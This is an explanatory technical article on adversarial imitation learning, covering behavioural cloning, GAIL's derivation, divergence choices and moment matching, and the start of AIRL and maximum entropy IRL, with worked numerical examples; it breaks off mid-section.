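# Adversarial Reward Learning: Training a Second Network to Stand In for an Unknown Reward

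## What problem does a second network solve?

Adversarial reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train an agent from recorded examples of good behaviour when nobody can write a formula for what the agent should achieve. Two neural networks learn together. One, the policy, produces the agent's behaviour. The other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish that behaviour from the recorded examples. Its output replaces the missing formula, so the policy scores well when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as a recording. The methods combine reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error against a numerical score, with the generative adversarial network, a 2014 technique for producing realistic images and other data.

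### States, actions and rewards

A program that steers a kart in a racing game receives a picture of the track several times a second and picks a steering angle each time. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the kart's position, heading and speed. The *action* is the steering angle. The *dynamics* are the rules, here the game's physics, that produce the next state from the current state and action. A *policy* is the rule by which the program picks actions, and it may be random, with a probability for each angle. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the kart got there.

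The model also contains a *reward*, a number for each step that says how good the step was. Control engineers usually work with a *cost*, which is the reward with its sign reversed. The sum of the rewards over a run is the *return*. Many algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, for some γ just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps ahead counts as 0.37. Reinforcement learning runs the policy, observes the rewards, and adjusts the policy to make actions with high returns more likely.

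All of this assumes that the reward is given, but for most real tasks it isn't. If the kart earns reward for speed alone, it can do well by circling at full throttle without finishing a lap. Real driving is much harder to score, because somebody has to combine progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel and passenger comfort into one number. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the rewards in 19 publications on driving by reinforcement learning and found that 13 of them included terms that rewarded a rule of thumb about how to drive instead of the outcome of the drive. One was a penalty for changing lanes, which would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Most, and sometimes all, of the rewards failed the review's basic checks, such as whether the reward prefers the better of two drives when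 people agree on which is better. The review covers one field and offers only anecdotal evidence that the same faults are common elsewhere.

Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses driving as its example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down, but which a competent driver can easily demonstrate.

### Copying the demonstrator

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning. The programmer records which action the demonstrator took in each state, then uses supervised learning to train the policy to predict the action from the state. This needs no reward and no practice on the track.

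The policy is prone to *compounding error* because its mistakes change its next inputs. A kart that steers slightly wide gets a view of the track that the demonstrator rarely had, so its next prediction is based on less data and is more likely to be wrong too. A photo classifier doesn't have this problem, because mislabeling one photograph doesn't affect which one comes next.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple calculation of how badly errors can compound. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it is on the demonstrator's path, and never returns to the path after its first error. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils the remaining H − t + 1 steps of an H-step run. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps, whereas a policy that always got back on the path would average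 0.1 errors over the same run. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises the loss to about 18.8, nearly four times as much, which is why textbooks call the penalty quadratic.

The kart example comes from an experiment in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). They trained a policy to imitate a human player on a track that floats in space, so a kart that leaves the road falls off. More laps of human driving did not reduce the falls. The laps were nearly all alike and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. Their method, DAgger, let the learned policy drive and had the human supply the correct steering for the states it reached. After 15 rounds, with about 1,000 data points in each, the kart stopped falling off. DAgger requires a demonstrator to be available throughout training.

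Researchers still disagree about how much compounding error matters in general. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the quadratic penalty shrinks to a linear one if cloning uses the logarithmic loss, the demonstrator is deterministic, the policy uses the same parameters at every step, and the set of policies the algorithm searches contains the demonstrator's own. The worst case is much worse for steering angles and other continuous actions. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a smooth, deterministic clone can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems where small disturbances die out on their own. This worst case does not always occur in practice. Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot that also had continuous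 actions, and its clones did no worse on longer runs. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) likewise found that compounding errors played a large part only with its smallest data set, which had 100 demonstrations.

Robot builders also have simple partial remedies. Many clones now predict a block of actions and carry out the whole block before taking another observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that an ordinary clone's error grows by a factor of 2 per step in the worst case. For blocks of k actions, its bound over H steps is (k + 1)^(H/k), which is a factor of about 1.32 per step for blocks of eight, provided the policy fits the demonstrator over the entire block.

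The exponential result of Simchowitz and colleagues applies to every algorithm that works from the recordings alone and returns a policy of that simple kind. It does not apply once the agent may also practise in the environment, as the adversarial methods for control allow.

### Inferring a reward

Cloning copies the demonstrator's actions, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that the demonstrator appears to be maximising. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy on that reward. The reward can still be useful in situations the demonstrator never encountered. For example, if the demonstrator's kart never spun to face backwards, there is no recorded action to copy in that position, but a reward for progress along the track still ranks turning round above driving on.

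Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. Doubling a reward does not change which policy is best. If the human player always drives fast down the middle of the road, the laps fit a reward for speed, for staying central, or for any mixture of the two. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. An IRL algorithm therefore needs a further rule for choosing among them.

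It also needs a form for the reward. Abbeel and Ng assumed the reward was a weighted sum of known features, so the algorithm only had to find the weights, but somebody still had to list the features. A neural network could represent the reward without that list if there were a way to train the network.

### The generative adversarial game

Generative modelling had a version of the same problem. It trains a network on a collection of data, such as photographs, to produce new samples of the same kind. But it is hard to write a formula for "looks like a photograph". In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a second network to do the scoring. Their generator G turns random noise z into a sample G(z), and their discriminator D estimates the probability D(x) that a sample x came from the real data. They likened the generator to counterfeiters and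 the discriminator to the police.

Each network has its own loss, a number that training pushes down:

- The discriminator's loss is the average of −log D(x) over real samples plus the average of −log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones. A real photograph that gets D = 0.9 adds 0.105 to the loss; one that gets D = 0.1 adds 2.303.
- The generator's loss, in the basic version, is the average of log(1 − D(G(z))), which falls as D rates the generated samples more highly.

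Training alternates between the two networks. The algorithm draws a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones and adjusts the discriminator's weights to lower its loss. Then it keeps the discriminator fixed, draws fresh noise, and updates the generator. Because D is a differentiable function of the image, the algorithm can compute how each pixel should change to raise D, and it adjusts the generator's weights to change the pixels in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues took one discriminator step for every generator step. Training the discriminator to completion each time would take too much computation and would overfit a finite data set.

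The basic generator loss, log(1 − D(G(z))), gives the generator almost no signal at the start, when the samples are poor and D is close to 0. D is the sigmoid of a raw score, so at D = 0.01 a small rise in that score lowers the loss by only 0.01 times the rise. The usual fix is to minimise −log D(G(z)) instead, which falls by 0.99 times the rise, about a hundred times as much. Both losses have the same fixed point.

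What does the discriminator converge to if the generator stands still? Write p for the density of the real data at some point x (roughly, how common samples like x are) and q for the density of the generator's output there. With equal numbers of real and generated samples, the contribution of x to the discriminator's loss is proportional to −p log D − q log(1 − D). Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p/D = q/(1 − D), and so

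D = p / (p + q).

If p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, then D = 0.8/1.3 = 0.615. Samples like x are more common in the data than in the generator's output, and the generator lowers its loss by producing more of them. If p = q, then D = 0.5 and the discriminator can do no better than guess at random.

Goodfellow and colleagues substituted this best discriminator into the generator's objective and showed that the objective reaches its minimum only when q equals p everywhere. They also proved that training reaches this minimum, assuming each step can adjust the density q directly. Real training instead adjusts the weights of a neural network, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the proof does not carry over because it relies on convexity.

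The formula includes q, so the discriminator's score is relative to what the generator currently produces. Once the generator matches the data, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything and no longer ranks any sample above another. This is harmless if you only want the images, but it's a problem if you hoped to keep the discriminator afterwards as a description of what makes a sample good.

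### The discriminator as a learned cost

For the generator, the discriminator is a loss function learned from data. This is useful in image translation, where the task is to turn one kind of picture into another, such as a street map into an aerial photograph. The obvious hand-written loss is the squared difference between each output pixel and the true one. Suppose that, given the map, a certain pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). Guessing either colour gives an expected squared error of 0.5, while mid-grey gives 0.25. The network therefore minimises this loss by averaging all the plausible pictures, which produces a blurry image.

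A discriminator penalises the blur, since real photographs are sharp. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, compared a network trained on absolute pixel error alone with one trained on pixel error plus a discriminator. They showed people a real aerial photograph and a generated one for a second each and asked which was fake. The pixel-error images fooled people on 0.8% of trials and the adversarial ones on 18.9%. That is a large gain, but the adversarial images were still far from perfect, since people who were only guessing would be fooled on 50% of trials.

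The same paper also reports weaker results. In the opposite direction, from photograph to map, the adversarial network fooled people on 6.1% of trials, and the difference from pixel error alone was not statistically significant. When the task was to label each pixel of a street scene as road, car and so on, training on pixel error alone got 86% of pixels right, while training on the discriminator alone got 74%. The correct labels are nearly unambiguous, so averaging does little harm and a discriminator has little to add. In a further test, the discriminator did not see the input picture and judged only whether the output looked real. The generator then produced almost the same image whatever the input, which fully met the discriminator's criterion without doing the task.

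If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a clone that minimises squared error steers down the middle and hits it. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) argue more generally that a model too simple to represent all the demonstrated alternatives will, under direct maximum-likelihood training, spread its output over the implausible region between them. Adversarial training instead favours covering fewer alternatives well, which gives less variety. They also remark that control researchers had long studied learned cost functions, as IRL, before generative modelling took them up, and they prove that one form of adversarial training is exactly equivalent to an existing IRL algorithm.

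### Actors and critics

Reinforcement learning had also used pairs of networks before. In actor-critic methods, the actor is the policy, and the critic learns to predict the return that follows from an action so that the actor can shift towards actions with high predicted returns. Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that a generative adversarial network is a modified actor-critic method in an environment where the actor sets every pixel of an image. The environment then displays either that image or a real one, at random, and gives a reward of 1 if the image is real and 0 if it is the actor's.

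The parallel has a limit, which explains why the two networks compete. An ordinary critic estimates a reward that exists independently of it, and its whole purpose is to help the actor earn more of that reward. In this environment, the actor cannot change the reward. The critic has only examples to learn from, so it gives high values to whatever features go with real images. As the actor learns to produce those features, they stop predicting the reward, and the critic lowers their value.

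Image generation, treated as an environment, has no states because one image has no effect on the next, whereas every turn of a kart's wheel changes what comes later. The generator learns by differentiating the discriminator's score through the image, but a game's physics engine usually can't be differentiated. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) handles both problems by passing the discriminator's output to a reinforcement learning algorithm as the reward.

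## How does a classifier's output become a reward?

GAIL trains its discriminator on state-action pairs, some from the demonstrations and the rest from the policy's own runs. The reward for each step is a simple function of D, the estimated probability that the pair came from the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon (2016) derived the method from IRL in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Many IRL algorithms of the time were very slow because they solved a whole reinforcement learning problem each time they adjusted the cost function. Ho and Ermon asked why anyone should do all this computation to learn a cost function if they only want a policy that acts like the demonstrator. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) teaches GAIL as one of three foundational methods, with behavioural cloning and DAgger.

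### The occupancy measure

The derivation describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. For a policy π, the *occupancy measure* is

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and P(s_t = s) is the probability that a run of π is in state s at step t. The sum runs over all steps from t = 0. If γ = 0.9 and a kart is in a certain state at steps 0 and 2 of every run and at no other step, the sum for that state is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. If the kart steers left there half the time, the entry for that state and "left" is 0.905. The entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying them by 1 − γ gives a probability distribution.

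A policy's expected discounted cost is the sum of ρ_π(s, a)·c(s, a) over all state-action pairs. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same return under every reward that depends only on the state and action, including the unknown one. The occupancy measure also determines the policy, because dividing each entry by the total for its state gives π(a|s).

An approximate match is also useful, because the distance between the two distributions limits how much worse the policy can be than the demonstrator. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (2021) uses this bound to justify the approach. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the probability of every set of state-action pairs differs by at most 0.01 between policy and demonstrator, their returns differ by at most 1.

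### From a learned cost to a match

Ho and Ermon start from maximum causal entropy IRL, which looks for a cost that is low for the demonstrator and high for other policies, and also gives policies credit for randomness. Write Ent(π) for the causal entropy, the discounted sum of −log π(a|s) that a run of π collects on average. Write ρ_E for the demonstrator's occupancy measure. IRL then solves

maximise over c: −ψ(c) + min over π of [Σ ρ_π c − Ent(π)] − Σ ρ_E c.

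The function ψ is a *regulariser*, a convex penalty on costs that keeps a flexible cost function from overfitting a small set of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning on the winning cost, with the same entropy bonus, produces the policy. Ho and Ermon showed in three steps that the cost drops out of this two-stage procedure:

1. Because each policy has exactly one occupancy measure, the whole objective becomes −ψ(c) + Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E)c − Ent(π), with ρ_π as the variable in place of π.
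2. This expression is convex in ρ_π and concave in c, and the possible occupancy measures form a compact convex set. It therefore makes no difference whether the maximisation over c or the minimisation over policies comes first.
3. With the policy held fixed, the best cost maximises Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E)c − ψ(c). That maximum depends only on the difference ρ_π − ρ_E. Mathematicians call it the convex conjugate of ψ and write it ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E).

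What remains is a problem about policies alone:

minimise over π: ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − Ent(π).

IRL followed by reinforcement learning is thus a way to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and ψ determines the penalty for a mismatch. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, although most of the paper's experiments use continuous ones.

If ψ is constant, any mismatch makes ψ* infinite, so the policy has to match exactly. Exact matching is useless with a finite data set, since the policy would have to avoid every pair that happens not to appear in the recordings. Another choice of ψ allows only weighted sums of hand-picked features as costs, which gives a version of Abbeel and Ng's method. This version scales well, but it may fail to copy the demonstrator if no such sum explains their behaviour.

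GAIL's regulariser allows any negative cost and averages a penalty over the demonstrations:

ψ(c) = Σ ρ_E · [−c − log(1 − e^c)], for c < 0.

Put this into step 3. The two terms in ρ_E·c cancel, and the quantity to maximise becomes Σ [ρ_π c + ρ_E log(1 − e^c)]. Now write the cost as c = log(1 − D) for some D between 0 and 1, so that 1 − e^c = D:

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over D of Σ [ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D)].

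This is the discriminator's loss from generative adversarial networks with its sign reversed, so finding the best cost for the current policy is the same problem as training the best classifier. If D is the probability that a pair came from the demonstrations, the cost is log(1 − D) and the reward is −log(1 − D). The original paper writes the cost as log D because Ho and Ermon let D stand for the probability that a pair came from the policy. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) restates the objective with the definition of D used here.

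The best classifier is again D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). Substituting it turns the expression into the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two normalised occupancy measures, minus a constant. This divergence is KL(ρ_E‖m) + KL(ρ_π‖m), where m is the average of the two distributions. Here KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only when p and q are equal. GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus λ·Ent(π), where λ ≥ 0 weights the entropy bonus. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still uses the same derivation and objective.

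### The training loop

A computer can't list every state of a large environment, so GAIL works with samples. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights by one gradient step, to raise D on the demonstrated pairs and lower it on the policy's pairs.
3. Hold the discriminator fixed and compute −log(1 − D) for every recorded step. For each action, add up the discounted rewards from that step on, and shift the policy towards actions with higher totals.

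The third step multiplies the gradient of log π(a|s) by the total reward that followed the action. Computing that gradient requires only the policy's formula, so this step needs no derivative of the physics.

Adding up later rewards also gives the policy information that cloning lacks. A steering angle that looks normal in the current state may still take the kart to a part of the road where the demonstrator never drove. The low rewards there reduce that steering angle's total, so the policy learns to avoid it.

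Ho and Ermon updated the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the action probabilities can move in one step. Their stated reason was noise in the gradient. In *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, Arenz and Neumann (2020) stress that large steps are also dangerous because the discriminator's reward is specific to the current policy and can quickly become invalid if the policy moves too far.

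### Three rewards from one discriminator

Implementations differ in how they turn the classifier's output, D, into a reward. Consider a problem with one state and two actions, left and right. The demonstrator goes left 80% of the time, and the policy currently goes left 50% of the time. The best classifier gives D = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 for left and D = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286 for right.

| Reward | Left | Right | Difference |
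|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| log D | −0.49 | −1.25 | 0.77 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.47 | −0.92 | 1.39 |

All three rewards favour left, the action the policy takes too rarely. Ho and Ermon's derivation gives the reward −log(1 − D). *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) describes GAIL with log D instead, which corresponds to the usual fix for weak gradients in image generators.

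Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses log D − log(1 − D) as its reward, which is the classifier's raw score before the sigmoid. For the best classifier, this equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π), so it is positive where the policy goes less often than the expert and negative where it goes more often. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, and log D is always negative. The sign matters when the agent can affect how long a run lasts.

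If the discriminator stopped learning at this point, the policy would maximise any of the three rewards by going left every time, which overshoots the demonstrator's 80%. Suppose the policy reaches the point of going left 95% of the time. A newly trained classifier then gives D = 0.457 for left and 0.8 for right, and the −log(1 − D) rewards become 0.61 and 1.61, so going right now earns more. With small enough steps, these corrections bring the policy to 80%.

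When the policy chooses left exactly 80% of the time, D is 0.5 for both actions, as it is for an image generator that matches its data. For both actions, the reward −log(1 − D) is then 0.69, log D is −0.69, and the sum of the two is 0. A new policy trained on this final discriminator would earn the same reward whatever it did, even though the demonstrator chose left four times as often as right. Only the trained policy retains the preference for left. For this reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count GAIL as an IRL method.

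If the entropy bonus has a weight λ above zero, the policy gains by being a little more random than the demonstrator, and D settles a little above 0.5 for left. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all but one of their tasks.

### The control experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were small, classic problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Another was Reacher, in which a jointed arm moves to a target. The other five were walking and running tasks, the largest of which used a humanoid with 376 observed quantities and 17 continuous controls. The demonstrations came from policies trained with TRPO on each task's true reward. The learners had no access to that reward, which Ho and Ermon otherwise used only to score the results.

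The comparison included behavioural cloning and two older apprenticeship methods with costs built from fixed features. All methods used the same policy network, with two hidden layers of 100 units. Each demonstration had about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives the average total reward on the five walking and running tasks, using the smallest data set for each task. "Feature matching" is the apprenticeship method that uses Abbeel and Ng's class of costs.

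| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

Cloning improved with more data. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 3,384 on Hopper and 3,719 on HalfCheetah. But on Humanoid, when both methods had 240 demonstrations, cloning scored 5,661 and GAIL scored 10,362.

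On Reacher, however, cloning beat GAIL. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11.0 and GAIL −67.2, which is worse than the −43.2 of a random policy. An entropy weight of 0.001 raised GAIL to −32.4. With 18 demonstrations, cloning still led, scoring −4.8 to GAIL's −8.3. Ho and Ermon's figures for the three classic tasks don't clearly support their statement that GAIL always beat the other methods there. Several methods tie on the pole-balancing task, and feature matching is slightly ahead on three of the four mountain-car data sets.

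The gains on the walking and running tasks are convincingly large, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The averages cover 50 runs, apparently of a single trained policy per data set, so we can't tell how much the result depends on a lucky training run. The demonstrations were also unusually sparse. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the standard protocol for such tests, which keeps only every twentieth step of a recorded run. Someone with real recordings could keep every step, which would give a clone much more to learn from.

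GAIL also needed a lot of interaction with the environment. On Hopper, it learned from about 200 demonstrated state-action pairs, but it collected 50,000 more in each of 500 training rounds, or 25 million in total. On Humanoid, it collected 75 million. Ho and Ermon describe this as comparable to the amount TRPO needed to train the demonstrators on the true reward. A simulator may run 25 million steps quickly, but a physical robot that acts 20 times a second would have to run continuously for two weeks. Ho and Ermon suggested starting with behavioral cloning and then continuing with GAIL to reduce the interaction needed.

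### Other ways to measure the mismatch

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is one member of a family. An *f-divergence* compares distributions p and q by averaging f(p/q) over q, for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Each one leads to a game of the same kind:

min over π, max over T: E_demonstrator[T(s, a)] − E_policy[f*(T(s, a))],

where E denotes an average, T is the second network, and f* is the convex conjugate of f. The policy's reward is f*(T). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents GAIL and AIRL as two choices of f. Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that f(u) = −log u gives KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), known as the reverse KL divergence, and that AIRL's reward is the one that goes with it, apart from a constant. Behavioural cloning also fits the scheme in part. It minimises a forward KL divergence, with the demonstrator's distribution first, but only between action probabilities and only in the demonstrator's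 states.

If the policy can match the demonstrator exactly, all these divergences reach zero at the same point, but they differ when it can't. Suppose a demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left in 49% of runs, passes it on the right in 49%, and hits it in 2%, and that only two policies are available to the learner. The committed policy goes left in 98% of runs, right in 1%, and straight into the obstacle in 1%. The hedging policy goes left in 25% of runs, right in 25%, and straight into the obstacle in 50%.

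| Divergence | Committed policy | Hedging policy | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.58 | 0.60 | Hedging |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.38 | 0.35 | Hedging |
| Reverse KL | 0.63 | 1.27 | Committed |

The forward KL penalises the committed policy heavily because it almost never goes to the right. The reverse KL penalises the hedging policy for hitting the obstacle in half its runs, which the demonstrator rarely did. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue on these grounds that cloning and GAIL often steer between alternatives when copying any one of them would do, and they recommend the reverse KL.

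Adversarial methods may beat cloning because they use the reverse KL, or because they match the states that the demonstrator visits as well as the actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested these explanations by modifying AIRL's reward to target the forward KL, and called the result FAIRL. On Ant with four demonstrations, cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. On HalfCheetah with 32 demonstrations, cloning scored 872, AIRL 8,347 and FAIRL 8,302, while DAgger, which can query the demonstrator, scored 8,418. They concluded that state matching accounts for most of the gain over cloning.

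That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it less strongly than the word "conclusively" in their paper suggests. It used three random seeds per method and no task with several distinct ways to succeed, where the direction of the KL should matter most. They acknowledge that such tasks would be needed to settle the second point. FAIRL's reward, −u log u with u = ρ_E/ρ_π, is also odd. Its average over the policy's runs is minus the forward KL, but in the two-action example it is −0.75 for left and 0.37 for right, so a policy step with this reward held fixed moves away from the demonstrator. FAIRL's good scores are therefore not clear evidence that minimising the forward KL works as well as minimising the reverse.

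State matching doesn't require demonstrations. In the same paper, the researchers drew target state distributions by hand, such as a sine curve for the tip of a robot arm, and trained policies to match them. On a pushing task, this worked much worse than reinforcement learning with the task's own reward.

All f-divergences compare probabilities point by point, so they can't measure how far apart two distributions are if they don't overlap. If the demonstrator always steers at 0 degrees, a policy that always steers at 1 degree and one that always steers at 20 degrees have the same, maximal Jensen-Shannon divergence from it. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, so it is 1 for the first policy and 20 for the second. A second network f estimates this distance by maximising the difference between its average output on the demonstrations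 and on the policy's pairs, under the restriction that its output changes no faster than its input. Arenz and Neumann credit a 2019 paper by Xiao and colleagues with using this distance for imitation. Using it is also one of the remedies for unstable training.

### Matching moments, and the length of the run

The Wasserstein distance belongs to a wider class, in which the second network picks the function f from a chosen set whose average differs most between the demonstrator and the policy. These averages are called *moments*. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) builds a theory of imitation on them. If the set contains the true reward and the policy matches the demonstrator's average for every function in the set, then the policy earns as much as the demonstrator, even if nobody knows which function is the true reward.

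The theory bounds how errors grow with H, the number of steps in a run. Suppose the largest remaining difference in averages is ε per step. For methods that use f to compare the demonstrator's runs with the policy's own runs, the total loss is at most of order εH. GAIL is a method of this kind, or close to it. For methods that only examine actions in the demonstrator's states, including cloning, the total loss can reach order εH².

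An example with a cliff shows where the extra factor comes from. Runs last 100 steps, and a policy that makes the wrong first move falls and stays at the bottom, losing 1 per step. Suppose it falls in 10% of its runs. Cloning measures error only in the demonstrator's states, where the mistake affects one step in 100, so the average error is 0.1/100 = 0.001, but the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. A discriminator is also given the policy's own runs, and in 10% of them the policy is at the bottom for nearly the whole run. To bring the average difference down to 0.001, the policy must fall in only about one run in 1,000, which reduces its expected loss to about 0.1.

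DAgger's bound falls in between. It is of order εμH, where μ measures how many steps the demonstrator needs to recover from a mistake. If recovery takes a step or two, DAgger does about as well as matching the policy's own runs to the demonstrator's. If recovery is impossible, as after a fall from a cliff, μ is as large as H and the bound is quadratic in H again.

Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the better bound comes with a harder learning problem. In a tree where each of 20 steps offers two actions and every action leads to a new state, a learner that must match whole runs faces 2^20, or about a million, possible paths, while cloning faces 20 separate choices between two actions. This search is one reason adversarial methods need so much practice. A small ε is also harder to reach in long runs where mistakes are permanent, because the policy has to make mistakes at a rate that shrinks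 as H grows. In their tests on two simulated robots, cloning eventually matched the demonstrator, though on one of them an algorithm that matched moments of the policy's own runs needed far fewer demonstrations.

Foster and colleagues dispute that cloning's loss must grow with the square of the run length H. Their linear bound is consistent with the cliff example because they count errors differently. The cliff calculation starts from a given average error per step, while they start from a given number n of demonstrations and ask how likely a run is to contain any mistake. Cloning with the logarithmic loss picks the policy that makes the recordings most probable. A policy that errs on 10% of first moves gives each recorded first move a probability of only 0.9. After 100 demonstrations, its likelihood is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, times that of a policy that never errs, so cloning does not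 pick it. The chance of a mistake somewhere in a run shrinks like 1/n however long the run is, and the loss is then at most of order H/n.

They also prove that in general no method can do better. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every imitation algorithm loses at least a constant times H/n, even if it knows the dynamics and can query the demonstrator. When the demonstrator acts at random, cloning does worse, and the number of demonstrations it needs for a fixed accuracy can grow with H². They prove that no other algorithm can avoid this in the worst case either.

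These results weaken the claim that GAIL must beat cloning on long runs, but GAIL may still do so. Foster and colleagues point to earlier proofs that practice in the environment, without further help from the demonstrator, improves the dependence on H in some settings. Their results also assume that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own, which may not be true for a network that learns from a human driver. If the network can't reproduce the driver's steering exactly, some errors will remain no matter how many laps it trains on, and a discriminator given the policy's own runs can still detect the errors that take the kart off the road.

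## How can a reusable reward be read out of the discriminator?

Once GAIL has matched the demonstrator, only its policy still contains what GAIL learned from the demonstrations. That's enough if the agent keeps doing the same task in the same environment. But if a wall is moved or one of the agent's legs is damaged, the policy may no longer work, and GAIL leaves no reward for training a new one.

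AIRL produces a reusable reward, though its training loop is almost the same as GAIL's. The main change is that the discriminator's formula includes the policy's action probabilities, so the network inside it only has to learn the part that doesn't depend on the policy. The formula comes from an older model of how demonstrators behave.

### The maximum entropy model

Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008, assumes that the demonstrator usually produces good runs and occasionally produces worse ones. Write τ for a complete run, with all its states and actions, and c(τ) for the sum of the costs along it. The model gives the run the probability

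p_c(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z.

The *normaliser* Z is the sum of exp(−c(τ)) over every run that the dynamics allow. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If there are only three routes to the finish, with costs 1, 2 and 4, then Z = 0.368 + 0.135 + 0.018 = 0.521, and the demonstrator takes the routes about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5% of the time.

To infer the cost, the algorithm looks for the function c that makes the demonstrations most probable. It does this by minimising the average of c(τ) over the demonstrations plus log Z. The log Z term prevents the algorithm from reducing the loss by lowering every cost equally. If every cost falls by 1, the average falls by 1 but log Z rises by 1, so the loss stays the same. The loss falls only when the demonstrations have lower costs relative to the alternatives.

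The model also removes some of the ambiguity in IRL. A cost of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, but under this model it predicts that the demonstrator takes all three routes equally often, which fits poorly if the demonstrator nearly always takes the first. Doubling the three costs changes the predicted shares to 88%, 12% and 0.2%, so we can infer the size of the costs from how random the demonstrations are. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that potential shaping still leaves a soft-optimal policy unchanged, so demonstrations can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping.

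The formula for p_c is correct only if the dynamics are deterministic. Gleave and Toyer show with a small example why it can't be extended to random dynamics just by multiplying exp(−c(τ)) by the probability of each transition. An agent can take a safe road to a goal, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and a very bad state the other half. Suppose the reward is 1 at the goal and −100 at the bad state. Without discounting, the extended formula gives the safe road a weight of e, the lucky shortcut 0.5e, and the unlucky one almost zero. It therefore predicts that a third of all runs are lucky shortcuts and that unlucky ones almost never happen. No policy can produce this distribution, because the agent can choose the shortcut but can't control how it turns out. The causal entropy version, from which Ho and Ermon derived GAIL, avoids the error by counting only the randomness in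 the agent's own choices.

### Estimating Z with a policy

Ziebart and colleagues computed Z exactly by dynamic programming, which works for small problems with known dynamics. A task with two actions per step and 100 steps has about 10^30 possible runs, and a robot that handles unfamiliar objects has no model from which to list them.

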